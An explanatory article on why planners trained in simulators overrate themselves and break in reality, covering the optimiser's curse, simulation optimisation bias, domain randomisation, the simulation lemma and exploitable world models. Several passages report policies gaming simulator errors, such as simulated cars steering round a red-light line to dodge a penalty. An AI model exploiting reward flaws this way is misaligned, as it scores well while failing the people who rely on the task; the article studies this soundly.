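# Overconfidence and brittleness in planners trained in simulation

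## Simulators, planners and the gap between them and reality

A planner is a program that chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences. Planners steer cars, keep legged robots upright and change airline bookings for customers. Many learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, which here means any substitute for the real world that responds to the planner's actions. No simulator is exact, so a planner trained in one learns the simulator's errors along with facts about the world, and some of those errors increase its reward.

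### Why planners train in simulation

A planner that learns to drive by trial and error needs to learn from crashes, which are rare and dangerous on real roads. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) reports that American drivers cover about 800,000 km for each police-reported crash, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in a harder setting such as San Francisco. At a steady 50 km/h, it would take nearly two years of nonstop driving to cover 800,000 km and record one crash. An untrained planner would crash far more often, but it would damage real cars and could injure pedestrians.

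A simulator removes both obstacles. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies to drive among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. One policy completed 630 years of simulated driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Companies with real fleets also rely on simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the millions of miles its driverless taxis travel on roads each week with tens of billions in simulation. In robotics, the case for simulation rests more on cost and repeatability. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that physical trials tie up hardware and people and can't be repeated exactly, whereas thousands of simulated robots can run at once, faster than real time.

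### Four kinds of simulator

The oldest kind of simulator uses hand-written equations of motion, with settings for quantities such as mass and friction. A computer solves the equations in small time steps. The errors in these simulators are mostly simplifications. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, mention friction, air resistance and sensor delay among the things that simulator builders leave out because they seem minor.

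Driving researchers also use simulators that replay a recording of real traffic, with the planner in place of one of the cars. The recorded cars cannot respond to the planner. If it brakes, the car behind carries on as it did in the recording. Waymo describes such traffic as "completely indifferent to your actions". Researchers often address this by controlling the other cars with a simple formula, such as the intelligent driver model, which sets each car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the car in front. The cars then react, though crudely, and the test changes from open-loop, which only compares a plan with a recording, to closed-loop, in which the planner's actions change what happens next.

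A learned world model is a simulator trained on data to predict what follows from an action. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates camera and lidar (laser-ranging) images and can continue a real event into one that never happened. There is no list of the errors in such a model because no one chose them.

The newest kind of simulator is a language model that simulates a person. To test an airline's booking assistant, developers prompt a second language model to act as a customer who wants to change a flight, and let the two converse. Any difference between this customer and real ones, such as in patience or clarity, is an error in the simulator.

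### Policies, returns and the sim-to-real gap

The Markov decision process is a mathematical model that covers all of these set-ups. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines it with five parts. The first two are a set of states, which are the situations that can occur, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after the planner acts. Each step has a reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

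A policy, written π, is a rule that maps situations to actions. Its return is the total discounted reward over an episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is then 100 steps, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still influence the planner's decisions.

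An invented example will help from here on. A delivery robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. It earns reward for quick deliveries and loses some for hitting things. Its simulator gives the floor too much grip. Suppose that the trained policy completes 96 deliveries out of 100 in simulation and 81 out of 100 in the building. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as

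G(π) = simulated score − real score,

which here is 15 percentage points. The definition requires the same measure on both sides, and that is harder than it sounds. A simulator can register every contact between two shapes, while a real bumper registers only the knocks that are hard enough to close a switch.

Aljalbout and colleagues use slightly different terms, which usefully separate the "reality gap" between the two environments from the "performance gap" between the two scores. The environments can differ a great deal while the scores agree. For example, a delivery robot that never exceeds a slow walk will do equally well on carpet, linoleum and simulated rubber. A simulator therefore only has to be accurate about what the policy relies on. They also take the absolute value of the difference in scores, which discards its sign. The sign matters for overconfidence, since a positive G(π)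 means that the planner scored better in simulation than in reality, and a negative one means that it scored worse.

### Where a mismatch enters

Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by whether the mismatch is in the transitions, actions, observations or rewards of the decision process. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme to agents built on large language models. The example of the robot's floor illustrates all four kinds of mismatch.

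The first gap is in transitions, or what happens after each action, and friction is one example. If the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real one 0.4, a robot braking as hard as the floor allows from 2 m/s stops in about 26 cm in the simulator and 51 cm in the real corridor. A policy under pressure to be quick will learn to brake late, and if it brakes 30 cm from a person, it will stop in time in the simulator but hit them in the corridor. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that no actual car could manage. The researchers then capped the available friction, so a car that entered a bend too fast ran wide. Too little simulated friction can also make a robot look better than it is. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports that simulators often underestimate friction,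 so the learned motor commands are too weak to get the real machine moving.

An action mismatch arises when the command the policy issues differs from the one the hardware carries out. For example, a real robot may have an anti-slip circuit that cuts motor power whenever a wheel loses its hold. If the simulated wheels never slip, the simulator's developers had no reason to include the circuit, and full braking in training becomes partial braking in the building. A delay is also an action mismatch. At 2 m/s, a robot travels 20 cm before a command that is a tenth of a second late takes effect. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies couldn't make meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little. They made the policies usable there by multiplying every steering and acceleration command in training by a hidden random factor between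 0.9 and 1.1. This is a small instance of domain randomisation, which means training across many versions of a simulator whose settings vary at random.

The robot also has to track its position, which it does by counting wheel turns. With perfect grip, the count gives the distance travelled. On linoleum, a wheel can spin while the robot stays put, or lock while the robot slides, and the observation is then wrong even though the sensor works. Most simulators remove this error by giving the policy the exact state of the world. Sisask and colleagues did this, and they call it the more fundamental limitation of their work, because on real streets walls hide some objects and detectors miss others.

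Rewards are the easiest part to overlook. The designers of the delivery robot never saw it skid in simulation, so they set no penalty for skidding, and the reward doesn't account for parcels that slide off the tray. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it on red. Some cars avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% of them to this behaviour. The other 84% or so occurred because the two simulators applied different rules. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. CARLA is a simulator too, so these findings are evidence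 about transfer between simulators, and transfer to real streets remains untested.

The boundaries between the four categories are partly arbitrary. An engineer could put the anti-slip circuit under transitions without changing anything. Errors in one category can also lead to errors in another, as Liu and colleagues note: a late action changes the outcome, which changes the reward. The scheme is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the robot's 15-point gap. It also applies to software. For a language-model agent, the observation is text, the action is a tool call, the transition is whatever the tool returns (including a timeout), and the reward may leave out the cost of the call.

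### Overconfidence and brittleness

People use "overconfidence" for at least three different things here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Overestimated performance is the simplest case, where the simulated score is higher than the real one. For example, the delivery robot scored 96 in simulation and 81 in reality. This gap doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The robot might just be a rule that maps sensor readings to wheel speeds, with no representation of its own chances of success.

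A planner's confidence is miscalibrated when the probabilities it attaches to its outputs don't match how often they succeed. For example, the robot might assign a 99% probability to getting through each doorway without a bump, but manage it only 90% of the time. This can happen without a sim-to-real gap, because the rate might be 90% in the simulator too. Confidence can also stay calibrated despite a large gap, if the robot lowers its probabilities enough as soon as it detects an unfamiliar floor.

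Developers can also trust a simulated score too much. A team makes this mistake if it reads a score of 96% as a forecast for the building. Another team may have the same robot and the same gap between simulation and reality, but it avoids the mistake if it knows its simulator overestimates performance and subtracts 15 points before making any decisions. Only evidence of what developers believed or decided can show whether they made this mistake.

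Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small or ordinary change in conditions. Muratore and colleagues use the word for learning methods that are sensitive to shifts in their inputs. A robot that completes 81 of 100 deliveries on a dry floor but only 30 after the floor is mopped is brittle, whatever anyone predicted. A robot that completes 81 on every floor in the building is not brittle, even if its simulator predicted more. A brittle robot can also show no gap between simulated and real performance until the floor is wet, if its simulator matches the dry floor exactly.

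Overconfidence and brittleness are studied together because they can share a cause. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". Behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong is called model exploitation. It raises the simulated score and leaves the policy dependent on a feature that the world may not have.

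### Early history

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a near certainty that programs which worked well on simulated robots would "completely fail on real robots", because real sensing and movement are so hard to model. He had in mind the then new idea of evolving robot controllers, which means breeding each generation from the best scorers in the last.

In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a careful simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and evolved small neural networks to drive it, some to avoid obstacles and some to seek a lamp. The simulator ran with no random noise in its sensors and motors, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, or with double that amount. They did five evolutionary runs for each task at each noise level. They loaded the networks onto the real robot and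 scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance the average scores were 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise; for lamp-seeking they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4.

One network evolved in the noiseless simulator scored highly by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which took it round and round the arena. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit, and it ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side. Noise in training stops a trick like that from scoring well, but networks can also exploit too much noise. One network from the double-noise simulator needed random jolts in its sensor readings to move forwards, and on the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered on the spot.

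Jakobi and colleagues scored the runs themselves, with only five runs per condition, and they say the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than most robots. Still, their result is at least as much evidence against Brooks's view as for it. The real behaviour always bore some resemblance to the simulated one, and with the right amount of noise some of the matches were nearly perfect.

A year later, Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, studied the case where the simulator is learned from data. ("Exploiting" here means making use of a model's error bars, which is close to the opposite of model exploitation.) The task was to move a cart quickly to a target without dropping a pole balanced on top. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points, all from gentle balancing, and computed the best plan assuming the model was correct. The plan worked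 from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the model's best path ran far outside the region the data covered.

The alternative planner used the same 50 points, but for each action it averaged the future penalty over all the next states the model predicted were possible, instead of using only the single best guess. Where data were thin, the predictions spread widely and included some states that counted as a dropped pole. The penalty of a million for that outcome raised the route's average. From a distance of 17 units, where the best-guess planner failed, this planner reached the target with a total penalty of 12,393. After two more rounds of collecting data and replanning, the total was down to 6,270, and the pole never fell. Schneider concluded that a model's ability to predict its own uncertainty matters at least as much as its accuracy where data are plentiful. The cart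 was simulated, so the experiment compared a learned model with hand-written physics.

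## Why the best plan in a simulator is usually overrated

Schneider's best-guess planner compared many paths for the cart and chose the one with the best predicted score. A path can get the best score because it is good, or because it passes through a region where the model's errors favour it. The score doesn't separate these cases, so picking the highest one also selects for favourable errors. The chosen plan therefore tends to be overrated, even if the simulator scores the average plan correctly.

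### Choosing among noisy scores

Suppose the delivery robot has ten plans to choose from, all with a true value of 0. The simulator scores each plan with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan picked at random would score 0 on average, which is correct. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and because the plans are equally good, that score is the largest of ten errors, which averages 1.54.

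The overestimate rises with the number of plans. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 standard deviations for 100 plans. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000 plans and 4.87 for a million. The growth is slow, but here the extra search only inflates the score. Reinforcement learning can try far more than 1,000 policies, although successive policies are often nearly alike and share most of their errors, so they amount to fewer independent draws.

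Real plans also differ in value. If their true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, and the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each makes up half of the winner's score on average. The winning plan is therefore worth about 1.77, and the simulator overrates it by the same amount.

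The winning plan is still a good choice. On average, a random plan is worth 0 and the truly best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51, so the planner gets about 70% of the value it would get with a perfect simulator. Larger errors make both the estimate and the choice worse. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the winner would score about 7.9 and be worth about 0.8.

### The optimiser's curse

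*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

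V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the right-hand one holds because w has the highest estimate. The last term is the estimation error for one fixed option, and this error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment V(w) − μ(w) therefore averages at least zero. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

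The disappointment is greatest when the options are hard to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. A mistake in the simulation made their published figures too low, so the figures here come from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With Δ = 0, the average disappointment is 0.85. With Δ = 1, it is 0.54 (originally published as 0.22), and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With Δ = 3, it is 0.07, and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

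The overestimate comes from errors that differ between plans. If a simulator gives every plan the same random bonus or penalty, all the scores shift together and no plan gains an advantage. The more of the error the plans share, the smaller the overestimate.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman stresses that the choices may be sound and that the mistake is to use the winning estimates as a forecast. Statisticians sometimes misread the curse as a claim about bad decisions. In Gelman's example, an analyst picks the better-looking branch at many separate points in a decision tree and then averages the results. Each pick adds optimism to the estimated value of the whole tree.

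Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and using Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior expectation. In the example with 100 plans, this means halving every score, which removes the average overestimate and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if the simulator is more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose that a fast plan scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and a slow plan scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. With the same prior as before, the fast plan's corrected value is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6 and the slow plan's is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so the robot should choose the slow plan. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. A developer who knew how wrong the simulator was about each plan would already have solved much of the problem.

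Recent measurements show that the curse can be large or absent. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) tests programs that use past data to choose which people should receive a treatment. When the same data was used to choose the people and to score the choice, the score was 6.9% too high on one dataset, IHDP, and 23.6% too high on a synthetic one. It was 0.2% too low on Jobs and 3.8% too low on Lenta. These low scores don't contradict the proof above, which covers only estimates that are unbiased before anyone chooses among them.

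The size of the overestimate also depends on the learning method. In simulations for *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, produced an extreme overestimate, while lasso regression and a type of random forest produced moderate ones. Refitting the models on resampled copies of the data did not reliably fix this, because the copies contain the same lucky errors as the original. It removed most of the forest's bias in one simulation but none of the lasso's. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that even a perfect correction would only remove the bias from the forecast, without improving the policy.

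### Simulation optimisation bias

A developer who doesn't know how slippery the floor is can train the robot in several simulators with different amounts of grip. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens to the optimism in this case. Let ξ stand for a simulator's settings, such as friction and mass, which come from some probability distribution. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a policy, and J(θ, ξ) for the policy's expected return in the simulator with settings ξ. Its average over the whole distribution is J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. Training can use only n sampled simulators, so it maximises the sample average

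Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

The simulation optimisation bias is the expected best score on the sample minus the best achievable average score:

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over all policies θ. To see why it can't be negative, take any fixed policy θ. On every sample, the best score is at least as high as this policy's score:

max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ).

Now average both sides over all the samples that could have come up. A fixed policy's sample average is unbiased, so the right-hand side becomes J(θ):

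E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ).

This is true of every policy, including the one with the highest J, which gives the inequality.

For example, suppose that half of all floors have good grip and half are slippery. A fast policy earns 10 on good floors and 0 on slippery ones, so it averages 5. A cautious policy earns 6 on either, which is the best achievable average. If the developer samples one simulator, there is a 50% chance of a good floor, on which the fast policy wins with 10, and a 50% chance of a slippery floor, on which the cautious policy wins with 6. The best score therefore averages 8, which is 2 above the best achievable average, so the bias is 2. The table extends the calculation to larger samples, with ties going to the cautious policy.

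| Simulators sampled | Average best score in simulation | Simulation optimisation bias | True average of the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 6.24 | 0.24 | 5.83 |
| 100 | 6.00 | less than 0.01 | 5.98 |

With one simulator, the developer expects 8 points on average and gets 5.5. Of the 2.5-point overestimate, 2 points are the bias and 0.5 is the loss from sometimes choosing the fast policy. The bias is an average, so it may not appear in a particular sample. For example, a developer who draws a slippery floor gets an accurate forecast. The bias is also zero if one policy is best in every simulator, because the sample then doesn't affect the choice.

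The bias never grows as n increases. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 overlapping groups of n. A policy's average score over all the simulators equals the mean of its average scores on these groups. Choosing the best policy separately for each group gives a mean score at least as high as choosing one policy for all of them. The expected best score on n + 1 simulators is therefore no higher than on n, while the best achievable average stays the same. In the example, the fast policy scores highest only if it gets good floors in most of the sampled simulators, which is rare when the sample is large.

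### Errors that every simulator shares

The average J(θ) is still an average over simulators, and the real building may not resemble any of them. The overestimate of a trained policy has two parts:

Ĵₙ(θ) − real score = [Ĵₙ(θ) − J(θ)] + [J(θ) − real score].

Sampling more simulators shrinks the part in the first bracket but not the second. Suppose that every simulator, whatever its grip, treats the parcels as glued to the tray. In the building they sometimes slide off, and the cautious policy earns 4 instead of 6. With 1,000 simulators the forecast is very close to 6, and using 100,000 would only make the wrong figure more precise. The close agreement between simulators would make a developer more confident in the forecast without making it more accurate.

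An error shared by all the simulators can matter even if it is tiny. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which a planner must keep expected harm, such as damage from collisions, within a fixed limit. The most rewarding action stays within the limit in every simulator but exceeds it in reality, so a planner trained on the simulators chooses that action however the developer weights them. This can happen even when all the simulators are arbitrarily close to the real environment. The example is contrived, but planners that maximise reward under a safety limit tend to end up near the limit, where a small error is enough to push them over it.

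### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the training program draws new values for settings such as friction, motor delay and sensor noise before each episode, and the policy earns reward for doing well on average. This makes it harder for the policy to gain reward by exploiting an error that occurs only under some settings. Some of the settings may also resemble the real world, even if the developer doesn't know which ones.

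The developer has to decide what to vary and how much. In their review, Muratore and colleagues advise starting with a few settings that matter for the task, since the computation needed to average over them grows exponentially with their number. Most researchers change the settings only between episodes. Changing the cube sizes in a simulated stack partway through an episode, for example, would make the cubes overlap or separate, and the stack would move for no physical reason. The noise has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough that the policy can still learn.

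*What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes successes and a limit of randomising simulators. In 2017 researchers trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. But in 2018 randomising the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to build a better model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. This fits the account of shared errors above, since varying the friction in a thousand simulators does not correct a motor model they all use.

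### When randomisation is guaranteed to work

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines how much performance a policy trained with domain randomisation can lose in reality. It defines the "sim-to-real gap" as the best possible policy's real-world score minus the trained policy's real-world score. This gap measures lost performance rather than the overestimation measured by G(π), so a policy with a small gap can still be overrated.

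In their simplest setting there are M simulators, and training draws one of them at random for each episode of H steps. The policy doesn't know which one it is in, but it can remember what has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the worst possible loss is H. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D, the diameter, limits how many steps it takes on average to get from any situation to any other. For fixed M and D, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

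The proof compares the randomised policy with a second policy that loses at most C points in every simulator, relative to the best policy for that simulator. The second policy's losses over all M simulators add up to at most MC. The randomised policy has the best average score, so its losses also add up to at most MC. None of these losses is negative, so its loss in the one simulator that matches reality is at most MC. The bound is only useful if C is small, so Chen and colleagues construct a second policy with a small C, which explores efficiently by learning about its surroundings while it works.

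On the two kinds of floor above, a robot without memory can do no better than the cautious policy's 6. A robot with memory could brake gently at the start, detect whether it slides and then choose its speed. It could earn nearly 10 on good floors and nearly 6 on slippery ones, an average of almost 8. If the simulators differ clearly enough for such a test to identify the right one, the bound improves, and the loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of H.

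The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One of the simulators must match reality exactly, or, if there are infinitely many, enough of them must be close to it and the policy must score similarly in all of these. Training must find the policy with the best average, which real learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to do. The robot must also be able to recover from any situation, because it learns nothing useful from a test that sends it down a flight of stairs. Chen and colleagues show that without this last assumption the loss can be proportional to H, the worst possible up to a constant factor. The same can happen with a very large set of simulators if too few of them are close to reality.

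Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is loose. With ten simulators, a diameter of ten steps and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below the trivial limit of H only for tasks longer than about 1.7 million steps. The theorem helps explain why randomisation can work, but it can't be used to predict how a particular robot will perform.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that first fits the distribution of simulators to recordings from the real system. They prove that, with enough data, the fitted distribution converges to the true settings if the simulator can represent those settings and the recordings reveal them. Recordings of a robot that never brakes hard, for example, contain little information about grip, so the method can only narrow the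 settings to a set that fits the recordings equally well. If no setting matches reality, the method converges to the one that fits the recordings best.

Other results concern linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that with a well-chosen distribution, the excess cost of domain randomisation falls at the best possible rate as data accumulate. The simpler method of treating the best estimate of the system as exact achieves the same rate, so randomisation has no advantage in this respect when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, robust control, which plans for the worst plausible system, does better than either method because it keeps the system stable. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) partly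 fills the gap about imperfect training with an algorithm that improves the average score at every step and, under a further condition, reaches the best policy. It leaves nonlinear systems, which include most robots, to future work.

### Deciding when to stop training

A developer can shrink the simulation optimisation bias by adding simulators, but it is hard to know when to stop because the bias depends on the best achievable average score, which nobody knows. In the same 2019 paper, Muratore and colleagues propose an algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), that estimates a related quantity called the optimality gap, which is the best achievable average score minus the current policy's average score.

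In each round, SPOTA samples a set of simulators and trains a candidate policy on them. It then samples several new sets and trains a reference policy on each one, starting from the candidate. Both policies run in the reference's simulators, with the same starting positions and the same random noise, and SPOTA records how many more points the reference earns. If a little extra training on new simulators brings a large improvement, the candidate was too closely fitted to the old ones. SPOTA uses these differences to calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap. If the limit is above the developer's threshold, SPOTA increases the number of simulators and trains a new candidate. Otherwise it stops.

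The comparison favours the reference because it is tested in the same simulators where it trained. The cautious policy from the earlier example is the best policy on average, so its true gap is 0. A reference trained on a single simulator beats it by 4 points whenever the floor has good grip, so the estimated gap averages 2. That equals the simulation optimisation bias for one simulator, because the average estimated gap always exceeds the true gap by exactly the bias, as Muratore and colleagues prove. The estimate is therefore conservative on average, and reducing it also reduces the bias.

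The proof requires each reference to be the best policy for its simulators. In practice, training often stops at a policy that is only locally best, and sometimes the candidate scores higher than the reference on the reference's own simulators. SPOTA then tries other references, and if none beats the candidate, it counts the gap as zero. A weak training algorithm could therefore produce a small estimated gap because the references are as poor as the candidate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains several policies that serve only as references.

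Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 runs on the first machine and ten on the second, with no further training. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two Ball-Balancer trials and in every Cart-Pole trial. SPOTA's policies succeeded in most cases.

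This is good evidence for randomisation, at least on two small balancing tasks. It is weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because policies from EPOpt, an older method that randomises the simulator without SPOTA's test, also mostly succeeded. Every policy lost more performance between simulation and reality on the Cart-Pole than on the Ball-Balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear whose effects were missing from all their simulators. SPOTA can't detect such an error because its confidence limit applies only to new simulators from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a real machine falls within that distribution.

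To correct for a shared error, the developer needs some information from the real machine. BayRn, the method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020), trains a policy on one distribution of simulators, runs it a few times on the robot and uses the score to choose the next distribution. The simulators don't have to match the robot's physics, because only the policy's performance on the robot counts. The method transferred policies to a real swinging pendulum and to a robot arm that catches a ball in a cup. The experiments took 700 real runs in total, including those for the methods it was compared with. The optimiser's curse applies here too, on a smaller scale. If a developer tries 20 distributions and reports the best average from a few noisy runs each, that average is probably too high, so the developer needs fresh runs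 of the chosen policy to get an unbiased score.

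## How small simulator errors can reverse the ranking of plans

A developer can tolerate inflated scores as long as the simulator ranks the plans correctly, but it doesn't always. A developer who trains the delivery robot only on floors with good grip, for example, will choose the fast policy, which is the worse one in a slippery building. Floors with good grip are very different from slippery ones, though, and most developers try to keep their simulators close to reality. How badly can a simulator misrank plans if it is only slightly inaccurate?

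### How one-step errors accumulate

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the difference between a policy's return in a simulator and its return in reality. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and that the simulator has the rewards right but the transitions slightly wrong. For a given situation and action, the total variation distance is the share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next states. If the real robot slides 3% of the time when it brakes at a doorway, and the simulated robot slides 2% of the time, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all situations and actions. Then, for every policy,

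|simulated return − real return| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice in this formula. A step that leads to the wrong place can change all the reward that follows, up to 1/(1−γ) points, and this can happen on each of the roughly 1/(1−γ) steps that count. Doubling a long horizon therefore roughly quadruples the possible error. Errors in the rewards accumulate more slowly because they don't change where the robot goes. An error of up to r points per step adds at most r/(1−γ) points in total.

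Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original bound is too pessimistic for long horizons. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, and after enough steps the misplaced shares add up to more than 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the simulator and reality still have in common. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. The bound becomes

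1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100 points.

| Transition error δ | Original bound (points) | Tight bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

This bound can't be lowered in general, because a simple case reaches it. A robot earns 1 point for each step it keeps moving. The real robot never stops, but the simulated one jams permanently with probability δ at each step. With δ = 0.01, the real return is 100 and the simulated return is about 50.

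The bound compares the same policy in two environments. Choosing a policy in the simulator can lead to a loss of up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underrate the policy that is actually best by the full bound and overrate the chosen one by the same amount.

### Reversed preferences

The lemma treats an error that shifts every score equally in the same way as one that changes the order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, study the order directly. They call a simulator and the real environment exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

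J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π),

where J is a policy's expected return. This is broader than the usual meaning of model exploitation, because the pair only has to exist. A planner may never choose π′.

The definition excludes pairs in which one environment is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return in it, and pairs that are equivalent, meaning that both environments rank all policies identically. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every other pair is exploitable if the set of available policies contains an open set. If an open set contains a policy, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The result therefore covers a robot that can freely set its probability of braking in each situation, but not one limited to ten fixed plans.

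The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. The return changes smoothly as the point moves, so it has a gradient at each point, which is the rate at which the return changes as each probability rises. Suppose the delivery robot has two adjustable probabilities, one for taking a shortcut through the lobby and one for braking early at corners. In the simulator, each extra percentage point of either adds 1 point to the return. In reality, the shortcut still adds 1 point, but early braking adds 1.2 because the real floor is slightly more slippery. If the shortcut probability rises by 11 percentage points and the early braking probability falls by 10, the simulated return rises by 11 − 10 = 1 point while the real return falls by 12 − 11 = 1 point, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

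The same argument applies wherever the two gradients point in different directions, even if the angle between them is tiny. Moving in some direction then increases the simulated return and decreases the real one, so a short enough step in that direction gives two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. The simulator avoids such reversals only if the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the simulator and reality are then equivalent, so a policy with a higher real return always has a higher simulated return. This is because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and if the gradients of such functions line up in a small region, they line up everywhere.

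Restricting the robot to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose returns fall short of the best by less than some fixed amount. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

Finite lists of policies are harder to characterise. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, when the rewards are wrong instead of the transitions, a finite list nearly always allows an imperfect reward function that does not reverse the order of any two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample to the same guarantee for transitions, but it is harmless because every possible simulator ranks the task's three policies correctly, so no imperfect ranking exists.

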